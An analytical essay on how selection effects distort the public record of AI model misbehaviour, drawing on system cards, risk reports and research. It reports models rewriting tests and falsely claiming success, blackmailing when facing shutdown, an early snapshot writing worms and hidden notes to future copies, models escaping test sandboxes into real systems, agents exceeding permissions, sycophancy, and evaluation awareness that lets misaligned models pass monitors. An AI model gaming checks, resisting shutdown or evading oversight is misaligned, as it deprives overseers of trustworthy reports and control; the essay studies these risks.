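# Selection effects on which AI model behaviour reaches public view

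## How selection changes what outsiders see

Large AI models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series answer questions, write software and operate computers for a very large number of people. Almost all of this is hidden from public view, because conversations stay between a user and a company's servers, and the companies run most of their tests on their own machines. Anyone else who wants to know how the models behave has to rely on the public record, which is everything about model behaviour that people outside the developer (the company that builds the model) can read or observe. It includes published test results, news stories, screenshots and databases of incidents.

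Cases of model behaviour do not reach public view at random. According to LessWrong's *Observation Selection Effect*, an entry in the online forum's reference pages, a selection effect occurs when things with a certain property are more or less likely to end up in a sample than things without it. Outsiders get a distorted picture of model behaviour when their chance of seeing a case depends on what the case is like. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* gives an example from polling. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* took the addresses for an election poll mainly from telephone books and car registries. It predicted a large win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. Roosevelt's support was especially strong among the poor, who often had neither a phone nor a car.

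Outsiders most want to know about misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developer or user did not intend. Selection can hide it or exaggerate it. When testers catch a fault before release, the public does not see it, while a frightening output from a laboratory test can spread worldwide.

### One misbehaviour, from the run to the newspaper

Suppose an engineer asks an unreleased coding model to repair a program that fails its tests. The model rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes, then reports that the repair worked. This is mild misalignment that nobody has seen yet.

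If a model doctors a test, whether anyone at the company notices depends on who or what reads the transcript, the log of everything the model wrote and did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that read transcripts of tests on unreleased models and look for attempts to break out of the test environment. A monitor with that job could easily miss a doctored test. The model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being evaluated, which is called evaluation awareness. It may then leave tests untouched in the laboratory but rewrite them when working for a customer.

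Suppose a monitor does flag the run. The model still has to pass the release gate, the tests and decisions that come before outsiders can use it. If the developer shelves the model, outsiders never see it or its fault. The developer can also release it anyway or apply more safety training, which follows the main training run and is meant to remove unwanted behaviour. If engineers collect examples of doctored tests, train against them, and find that doctored tests become rare, the model may have stopped cheating, or it may now leave the tests alone and write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, which the monitor does not catch.

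Next, the developer decides what to report, usually in a system card, the document published with a model to describe its tests and known problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covered safety tests before deployment and "reward hacking" (scoring well on a task without doing what the task was for), and it included, for the first time, a detailed assessment of misalignment risks. The developer might give the doctored test a paragraph there, count it towards a percentage in a table, or leave it out.

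Then customers start using the model. Most of those who receive a test the model has doctored see that everything passes and don't look further. One notices and fixes the program by hand. Another posts a screenshot, and because the model's excuse is funny, thousands of people share it and a reporter calls the company. Newspaper readers see only this one case, and its chance of reaching them depended at every step on what kind of case it was.

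### Eddington's net

*The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), by the astronomer Arthur Eddington, contains the best-known illustration of selection effects. A fish expert casts a net and concludes from the catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that the sea holds plenty of smaller creatures, which pass through the net. The expert replies that anything the net cannot catch is outside the science of fish. A second, more tactful onlooker points out that the expert could have reached such a generalisation more easily by examining the net and how it is used. Measuring the mesh would have been enough to arrive at the two-inch rule.

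The error in the rule about gills is harder to see, because the mesh sorts creatures by length, not by how they breathe. But most copepods, tiny crustaceans abundant in every ocean, have no gills, and they are small enough to slip through. Filtering on one property also distorts the record of every property correlated with it. If users post only the outputs they find funny, the record will also be skewed by topic and language, to the extent that those correlate with being funny.

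*Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (Kotzen, 2012) uses probability to analyse what a net's catch shows. A pond contains either mostly large fish or mostly small fish, and each cast brings up exactly one. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence by dividing the probability of an observation under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. Suppose nine fish in ten are large on the first hypothesis and one in ten on the second. With a fine net, catching a large fish has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of the first. If the holes are too wide to hold small fish, the cast brings up a large fish whichever hypothesis is true, so the ratio is 1 and the catch is not evidence for either.

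People disagree about how much detail about the selection process an observer should take into account. An observer who ignores how the process filters what they see will be misled. But if they include everything, even the fact that this particular observation reached them, the observation becomes certain under every hypothesis and so can't be evidence for any of them. Philosophers have tried to say which details to include; Kotzen thinks the attempt is misguided and reformulates the underlying principle instead. For model behaviour, it seems good enough to describe the selection process as it was before it produced the observation. That description includes which tests the developer ran and what it had promised to publish, but not the fact that a particular scandal came out.

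Kotzen's pond is also simpler than the real situation because every cast catches something. Real monitoring often finds nothing, so the number of catches is informative too.

### Ten reports from two very different models

Three quantities determine how many reports to expect. Exposure (N) is the number of conversations, tasks or runs in which the behaviour could have occurred. The rate (r) is how often the model shows the behaviour per conversation, task or run. The passage probability (s) is the chance that a behaviour which occurred ends up in the public record. Then:

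expected public reports = N × r × s

If a model has a billion conversations and misbehaves in one in a million of them, the behaviour occurs a thousand times. If one customer in five notices it, and one in twenty of those writes about it in public, then s, the share of occurrences that are publicly reported, is 1 in 100, and the public sees ten reports. A model that misbehaves ten times as often, but whose misbehaviour is ten times less likely to become public, would also produce ten reports over the same number of conversations.

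| | Exposure (N) | Rate (r) | Occurrences | Passage probability (s) | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Model B | 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

Nobody can tell these models apart by counting reports. If occurrences are independent of one another, the chance of seeing exactly ten reports is about 12.5% for either model, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it would be for any other count. The count becomes informative if s is known. If s were 1 in 100 for both models, model B should have produced about a hundred reports, and a count of ten would favour model A's rate by a factor of roughly 10 to the power 29. The true factor would be far smaller, because real reports are not independent: one famous case prompts people to look for others. But the outsider does not know s, and most methods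 of correcting for missing evidence are ways of narrowing down its value.

The steps in the imagined case also change different terms in the formula. A release gate that stops a model sets its public exposure to zero. Safety training lowers r if it removes a habit and lowers s if it only makes the habit harder to notice, and reports fall in both cases.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) make the same split for databases of AI incidents. They point out that a raw count mixes how likely people are to observe and report incidents with how much the systems are used and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure. A rising count may therefore mean that models have become worse, that more people are using the same models, or that more journalists are covering the subject. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) code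 18 incidents involving AI agents but decline to estimate how often such incidents happen, because the record is "selected by disclosure and by observed departure".

Using a single value of s is a simplification, because s averages over cases with very different chances of becoming public. Suppose that, over the same billion conversations, a model makes 10,000 dull errors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming public, and 100 dramatic ones, each with a 1 in 10 chance. On average, the public sees one dull error and ten dramatic ones, even though dull errors were a hundred times as common. Someone who reads the ten dramatic reports will overestimate how dramatic the model's errors typically are and underestimate how often it goes wrong.

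### When the selection can be ignored

Outsiders can estimate how often a model misbehaves from a small share of its transcripts if that share is chosen at random. Suppose a developer publishes one transcript in every thousand, picked by a random number generator. If one published transcript in 500 contains a doctored test, then about one run in 500 does overall. The small sample makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it. Now suppose a lawyer first removes the transcripts that look worst. The public gets nearly as many transcripts as before but can no longer work out the rate from them, because a transcript's chance of being published now depends on how bad the behaviour in it looks.

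In the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a television game show, a car stands behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and shows a goat. Switching to door 2 now doubles the contestant's chance of winning, though most people think it makes no difference. Rosenthal (2008), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, solves the puzzle by asking how probable the host's action was for each position of the car. If the car is behind door 1, the host could have opened either of the other doors, so he opens door 3 with probability 1/2. If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 3, he never does. The doors started out equally likely, so their new chances are in the proportion 1/2 to 1 to 0, which makes them 1/3, 2/3 and 0.

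Rosenthal then varies how the host opens a door. In one variant, the host slips on a banana peel and falls against door 3, which happens to hide a goat. A fall against door 3 is certain to reveal a goat whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so each of those doors now has a 1/2 chance of hiding the car, and switching gains nothing. In another variant, a tired host opens the lowest-numbered door he can, so if he opens door 3, the car must be behind door 2. The contestant sees door 3 open to show a goat in every version, but the chance that switching wins depends on how the door came to be opened.

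Heitjan and Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, stated the general condition. Coarse data narrow the truth to a set of possibilities without giving the exact value, as rounded or missing figures do. The contestant who sees a goat behind door 3 has coarse data: the car is behind door 1 or door 2. Such data are "coarsened at random" when the chance of receiving the observation is the same in every situation that fits it. In the notation of Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, where U is the set of possibilities left open by the observation:

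Pr(observe U | w) = Pr(observe U | w′) for all possible situations w and w′ in U

The slipping host meets the condition, but the knowing host breaks it because his chance of showing U is 1/2 in one situation and 1 in the other. When the condition holds, a reader may treat "I was shown U" as meaning only "U is true". Heitjan and Rubin also require the quantities that govern the facts to be distinct from those that govern the coarsening. A developer that grew more secretive as its models grew worse would violate this second requirement.

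Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition, coarsening at random, holds fairly rarely. It is guaranteed only when the possible observations never overlap. In the Monty Hall problem, a host who must always show a goat can say "not door 2" or "not door 3". These messages overlap because both leave door 1 possible, and Grünwald and Halpern prove that no such host can meet the condition for both. They also report a theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any pattern of observations is compatible with coarsening at random. Outsiders therefore cannot establish that a developer chose its published transcripts fairly without knowing how it chose them.

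### Gaps with and without a label

*A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* quotes a story from Francis Bacon about a man who is shown a temple picture of people who made vows to the gods and then survived shipwreck. When asked whether he now admits the gods' power, the man asks where the people who drowned after their vows are painted. Nobody had painted them, but Bostrom remarks that people on shore could have noticed they were missing.

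Astronomers use different terms for missing data depending on whether the missing cases can be counted. *Statistical Methods for Astronomy* (2012) calls data "censored" when astronomers observe a known list of objects and some are too faint to measure. Those objects stay in the data, each with an upper limit on its brightness. Data are "truncated" when astronomers survey the sky without a list, so objects too faint to detect leave no trace and their number is unknown. The term "censored evidence" covers both cases when used in a wider sense, to mean evidence that lost some of its cases, by accident or by choice, before the observer saw it.

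Knowing how many tests were run makes a large difference to what outsiders can conclude. If a developer ran 100 tests and published 90, of which two went badly, the true share of bad results is between 2% and 12%. If outsiders don't know how many tests there were, the 90 published results set no useful upper limit on that share. Some developers' documents do contain labelled gaps. For example, the contents list of a risk report that Anthropic issued in early 2026 has an entry reading only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that something is missing and where.

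Between April and July 2026, Claude looked safer to outsiders than it was, because they could not tell that incidents were missing from the public record. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. Anthropic had not noticed, and neither had the two affected organisations that it managed to reach. Anthropic searched its transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed a break-out by OpenAI models, and published the result as *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Until then, the public count of such events at Anthropic was zero, although three had occurred. A wider search later found a fourth incident, after covering 481 million transcripts according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts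 to find four models*.

Publication, by contrast, made the behaviour seem more common. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gave no denominator, though the article did. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs and found the behaviour in six, or about one in 23,500. The task in those runs was to attack something, so the figure doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The news took even longer to reach other records. The entry in a public incident database, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September.

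Claude's blackmail threats are a clearer case of selection making a model look more dangerous. Digital Watch's *Safety experiments spark debate over Anthropic's Claude AI model* describes the attention they received after a senior Anthropic executive spoke about them. Researchers had built fictional scenarios to bring out the worst behaviour they could. In these scenarios, Claude faced shutdown and had access to sensitive information. The results are good evidence that the models could produce blackmail under that kind of pressure, but almost no evidence of how often they do so in ordinary conversations, where the same combination of threat and opportunity seldom arises. A reader who sees only the retelling can't tell how much the scenario contributed.

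The blackmail story is also still being reported, although it concerns older models. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports the company's statement that newer models no longer show the behaviour at all. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog is more guarded, reporting "substantial progress" on the original blackmail tests. Good results on tests that the developer wrote and has had time to train against are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can improve on known scenarios without improving as much elsewhere.

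## Filtering models before release

When an unreleased model fails a test, its developer can discard the model or train it until it passes. Either way, outsiders see a released model with a good test result. But that result is much better evidence of alignment if the developer discarded the models that failed. How much better depends partly on how many failed, which outsiders usually don't know.

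### From candidate to release

A candidate is a version of a model that the developer might release. Engineers save copies of the model, called snapshots or checkpoints, during training and can test any of them. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 throughout fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, so the decision to release it did not depend on a single test at the end.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks for ChatGPT updates. Engineers test an update on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff talk to it at length and judge how it feels. Safety tests, which can block a launch, mostly cover direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checks its most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with bioweapons, and has people inside and outside the company try to make them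 misbehave. Finally, OpenAI gives the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and studies their ratings and how they use it.

After checks like these, the developer can release the candidate, retrain it and test it again, discard it, or keep it for its own staff. The public learns how an unreleased candidate behaved only if the developer reports it or somebody leaks it. Filtering can also make a released model look worse than it is, when people attribute to it a frightening result from an unreleased version.

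### Discarding failures or training them out

In March 2025 alignment researchers argued over a worked example. In it, a developer has a long list of training ideas, most of them bad, so a model trained using a randomly chosen idea has a 10% chance of being aligned. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

Suppose the developer discards every candidate that fails and trains a new one on another random idea, until one passes. Out of 100 candidates, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. In general:

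odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

The odds before the test were 1 to 9, and the test's likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds afterwards are even.

The developer could also train the model with a penalty for failing the test. The example assumes that small changes to a model's internal numbers can turn any misaligned model that fails into a misaligned one that passes. Training makes small changes that reduce the penalty, so models that would have been misaligned and failed will probably be misaligned and pass. The test would then no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones, and the chance of alignment would stay at about 10%. This is a judgement about how training tends to go, since a penalty could also push some models towards alignment. The result for discarding models that fail, however, follows from the assumptions.

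Discarding models that fail an alignment test helps much less when aligned models are rare and the test is poor. If 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned candidates are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

One objection is that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, because the same people think of them and apply them to similar models and data. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. If the first candidate passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and after five failures and a pass, it is about 1 in 59,000. For someone who knows only that a candidate eventually passed, the chance is 10%, the same as before any testing, because a developer who keeps trying will eventually get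 a pass even if every idea is bad.

Another objection is that discarding models that fail a test differs only in degree from training models to pass it. Developers look at what failed when they choose what to try next, which gradually fits their methods to the test. Experience with ordinary machine learning suggests that this does less damage than direct training. Engineers routinely choose between image classifiers by their scores on validation data, which they keep out of training. They can overfit to those data too, but the problem is usually much milder.

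Training against a test can be the better choice. In the main example, the test multiplies the odds of alignment by nine. If training against the test makes it worthless, the training must also multiply the odds by nine to break even, raising the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%. That could happen if the penalty steers a model early, before bad behaviour becomes hard to change. With the poor test in the weaker case, doubling the odds would be enough. A developer therefore loses less by training against a bad test than against a good one.

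Developers can also train against a test by accident. Many check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of misalignment. This check is less useful if training has rewarded reasoning for looking good. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's disclosure that chains of thought had leaked into reward calculations during several training runs. The leak affected an estimated 5.1% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and between 0.2% and 1.4% for three other recent models. By thezvi's account, Anthropic believes this made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. The company had several times believed it had removed almost all such leaks, then found more.

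### The missing count of failures

Suppose two developers use the same test, which correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones, and each discards failures until a candidate passes. One developer's training method produces aligned models 50% of the time, and the other's does so 10% of the time. Half of the candidates from the stronger method pass, and 90% of those are aligned. From the weaker method, 18% pass, and only half of those are aligned.

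Suppose an outsider sees one released model and thinks each method is equally likely to have produced it. The number of failures before the pass helps the outsider judge which method was used, as the table shows. Knowing only that a candidate eventually passed doesn't help, because that happens with both methods. The table's last column gives the chance that the released model is aligned, averaged over the two methods.

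| What the outsider knows | Probability with strong method | Probability with weak method | Likelihood ratio | Chance the model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate eventually passed | 100% | 100% | 1 | 70% |
| The first candidate passed | 50% | 18% | 2.8 to 1 for strong | 79% |
| One failed, then one passed | 25% | 14.8% | 1.7 to 1 for strong | 75% |
| Two failed, then one passed | 12.5% | 12.1% | about even | 70% |
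| Five failed, then one passed | 1.6% | 6.7% | 4.3 to 1 for weak | 58% |
| Ten failed, then one passed | 0.05% | 2.5% | 51 to 1 for weak | 51% |

Outsiders who don't know how many candidates failed before the released model can trust it too little or too much. If the first candidate passed, their trust is 70% when it should be 79%, and if five failed first, their trust is too high. The released model and its test result look the same in both cases.

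Limited budgets change this somewhat. The weak method needs between five and six candidates on average to get a pass, and few companies could afford to discard that many large training runs. If both developers would give up after three failures, the strong method produces a release 87.5% of the time and the weak method about 45% of the time. A release alone is then evidence for the strong method, by about 2 to 1. But a company that can't afford to discard models is also more likely to retrain the ones that fail, and the number of failures then can't be interpreted as it is in the table.

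A count of unreleased models would not be enough to judge a developer's methods. Anthropic states in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that it routinely trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models" with no intention of releasing them. Anyone who counted those as failures would judge the company's methods too harshly. Counting snapshots separately could also mislead, because ten snapshots of one model can all fail from a single fault. An outsider would need to know how many separate candidates the developer had meant to release, how many failed, and whether it replaced or repaired each failed one.

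### Failed versions that outsiders heard about

The best-known failed version is an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reports in its May 2025 system card that it hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, to examine the snapshot. Apollo gave the snapshot system prompts (instructions at the start of a conversation) that invited scheming, and found that it used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. The snapshot tried to write self-spreading computer worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally.

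Anthropic had seen much the same in its own tests. It attributed most of the behaviour to a severe tendency to obey harmful system prompts. With the right prompt, early versions would plan terrorist attacks or look for weapons-grade nuclear material on the dark web. The company discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes to the training, because it did not think the omission was the only cause. Early snapshots had almost always complied when a system prompt asked for help selling sham medical products. The final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

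Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model, and relied on similar scenarios of its own to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. The public therefore has an outside group's assessment of the snapshot, but only Anthropic's own assessment of the released model. Quoting Apollo's advice as a judgement on the released Claude Opus 4 makes that model look worse than the evidence supports, particularly because most of the tests included an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost". However, if the final model was led to believe that it had already escaped from Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue the escape. Anthropic had added training against this only very late, and the behaviour was still largely present at release.

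A 2026 system card gives results from one test for two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic started the model partway through a task in which it had already taken small actions that compromised research, and checked whether it would keep doing so. An earlier checkpoint continued in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the card had given only the later figure, readers could still have compared the models but would not have known that the rate had recently been much higher.

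The most dramatic stories about Mythos Preview also came mainly from versions that Anthropic later replaced. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic described the final version as greatly improved, but did not claim that reckless and deceptive behaviour had disappeared.

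The more easily a misaligned version could pass, the less that improvement can be trusted. In its risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, but still judged the overall risk very low. It argued that its assessment would probably have caught a model that consistently pursued a bad goal of its own. In the formula above, this means that P(pass | misaligned) is small. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examines this claim on its blog under the name "reliability of the assessment".

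Evaluation awareness could help more misaligned models pass the filter. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, tools that inspect a model's internal activity indicated that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of behavioural test transcripts, without writing this in its reasoning. A model that suspects a test may not change its behaviour. But suppose the misaligned candidates in the worked example recognised the test 29% of the time and always passed when they did. Their chance of passing would rise from 10% to 36%, and the chance that a model which passed was aligned would fall from 50% to 22%.

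Anthropic restarted part of the training that produced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which was closer to discarding a model than repairing it. The company had built training data in which a model misbehaves and then reports itself. According to its August 2026 risk report, as quoted by thezvi, a bug meant that the training taught the model to misbehave as well as to report the misbehaviour. In a test of how readily the model continued from harmful text that testers had attributed to it, its rate was about twice that of Mythos Preview at a similar point in training. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but Anthropic still went back to a point before the bad data and trained again from there. This was more expensive than keeping the repaired version, but it removed the worry that the repair had only hidden the damage.

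### How GPT-4o's flattery passed

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it far more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

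By OpenAI's own account, results on the fixed question sets, including those on behaviour, generally looked good, but the sets were not broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy. No test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered misuse. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

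The staff who talked to the model came closest to catching its sycophancy. Some said that it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the good numbers over these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them exactly.

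The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it measured something very similar to what the training had rewarded. Among other changes, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and OpenAI's A/B tests also look at those ratings, along with users' preferences between answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Passing such a test can even be evidence of sycophancy. If 95% of sycophantic updates passed and only 80% of sound ones did, a pass would multiply the odds that an update was sycophantic by about 1.2.

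Users exposed the fault within days because it appeared in ordinary conversations, which a great many people were having. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback, gives a figure of 500 million ChatGPT users a week. Those users would be much slower to find a fault that appears only in unusual tasks or leaves no visible trace in an answer. Anyone generalising from this episode would therefore overestimate how quickly the public notices what testers miss.

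What the public sees may also make pre-release testing look less effective than it is. If OpenAI's checks had quietly stopped nine sycophantic updates before the one it released, the public would have seen the same thing as if they had stopped none. But after its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that reliably finding the most concerning behaviours before release "remains challenging".

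### Models outsiders cannot use

Developers also hold back models that have not failed any test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that shortly before ChatGPT came out, the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was not sure how safe the technology was and did not want to start a race. Outsiders could not have told from the delay alone whether the model had behaved badly.

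In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, which appeared to be more capable than anything it had released. Axios reports that staff use it heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. According to thezvi, it scored 62.8% on a test of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2's risks than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in capability. Research that covers only released models would miss anything new in Model 2.

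Misbehaviour by internal models can also go unnoticed inside the company. The August risk report describes an employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring. They gave an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, an open-ended job on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent could start further agents, and old instructions let these run without monitoring or permission checks. According to thezvi, people noticed because the agent deleted other jobs on the cluster, apparently by accident. If an agent had broken the same rules without disrupting anyone's work, the report might not have included it. Some checks now happen at this earlier stage too. IST notes that with Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of a model as an agent.

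Developers sometimes disclose that unreleased models misbehaved but give few details. In August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". thezvi reports that OpenAI had paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and put a larger run on hold. He adds that OpenAI has had failed training runs before and that other developers presumably have too. Altman's statement doesn't give the number of misaligned models, how often they misbehaved or how many models the company had checked, so an outsider can't add the case to the table above.

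Anthropic went further in November 2026 and paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The company also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay that Amodei said did not result from any safety or security risk. The pause on its own is weak evidence about how Anthropic's unreleased models behave, since a company might pause because its models worry it or because it is unusually careful. During the pause, outsiders will have direct experience only of Anthropic's older models and will rely on the company for news of anything more advanced.

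Embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access like that of employees, are one way to narrow that gap. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and proposes that the law should provide for them. Scripps News reports that he also wants risk assessments to cover models that companies use only internally. An embedded evaluator could find out how many candidates failed and whether the company discarded or retrained them, but the public would still depend on what the evaluator may publish.

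## Safety training aimed at visible failures

Developers can repair only the failures they know about. When someone notices a model misbehaving, in a test or after release, engineers train it on examples of better behaviour or penalise the bad behaviour, then run the tests again. If the failure is gone, the developer releases the model and reports the improvement.

Safety training aimed at visible failures can make a model look safer than it is. Failures that testers know how to spot become rare, while failures nobody has looked for may stay as common as before. The model can also look less safe than it is, because a widely reported failure tends to stay well known after the developer has fixed it.

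### What a clean retest can mean

When training stops a model from doctoring tests, as in the opening example, it may have removed the underlying tendency to pass off bad work as good. Or the model may still do this in settings that nobody tested, such as work on spreadsheets. It may also have learned only to hide the visible signs, by switching to a subtler cheat or leaving cheating out of its written reasoning.

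All three explanations predict a clean result on the original test, so that result does little to tell them apart. Other evidence can:

| What the training did | Original test | New tests unlike the training examples | Checks of the model's actions and internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the cause | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Left the behaviour in untested settings | Clean | Failures in some settings | Failures in the same settings |
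| Removed only the visible signs | Clean | Often clean | Failures that the model's words don't reveal |

A new test is most informative if someone designed it after training had finished, because the engineers can't have fitted the training to it.

Real repairs are often mixtures. Suppose 80% of a model's work is chat and 20% is agent tasks, and it misbehaves in 1% of each. Training then removes the problem from chat but leaves 70% of it in agent tasks:

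overall rate = 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 0.7% = 0.14%

The overall failure rate has fallen by 86%, but a developer that tests only chat would report a fall of 100%, because all the remaining failures are in tasks where the model can act on its own.

### Learning to cheat on code

The 70% figure comes from an Anthropic experiment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They took a model that had finished only its main training run and told it about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its instructions or through invented documents added to its training. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs that were open to those cheats.

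The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also became misaligned in ways no task had rewarded. It pretended to share its trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it sabotaged the code in 12% of runs.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with ordinary safety training, in which a model learns from human preferences between answers in chat conversations. The training reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of agent work.

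Three countermeasures helped: preventing the model from learning to cheat, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but its broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, probably because a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with being a bad character. Anthropic has since started using the method to train Claude.

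MacDiarmid and colleagues taught their model the cheats and chose tasks on which the cheats would work. Their results therefore show that chat training can leave problems in agent tasks, but give little evidence of how often released models have such problems.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for the same pattern in smaller experiments, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They built on an earlier finding that a model trained to write insecure code that users didn't ask for starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat seemed to prevent this. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the researchers asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the code in training, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave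 misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

The cue can be much less obvious than that. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on recipes, and every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A tester who had never seen the recipes would have no reason to ask about fishing.

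Adding good examples afterwards worked better than mixing them in. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on standard questions and fell to 0.41% with the coding cue, about ten times the rate without it. The standard test therefore missed some misalignment, but the second round of training had removed most of the problem in both settings.

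Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When a test included the same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if a different model had written the training examples, and 11.6% of the time if it had written them itself. In a related experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the examples also helped. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained their model on its own attempts, including reasoning, which may be why the method worked better for them.

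*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports experiments in which training on aligned answers about a subject made four models more misaligned on tests of that subject. In one model, training on physical safety raised the misalignment rate on physical-safety questions from 6.9% to 18.3%, while rates on other subjects mostly changed little. A general alignment test could easily miss such a narrow effect.

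### The blackmail test and the training that followed

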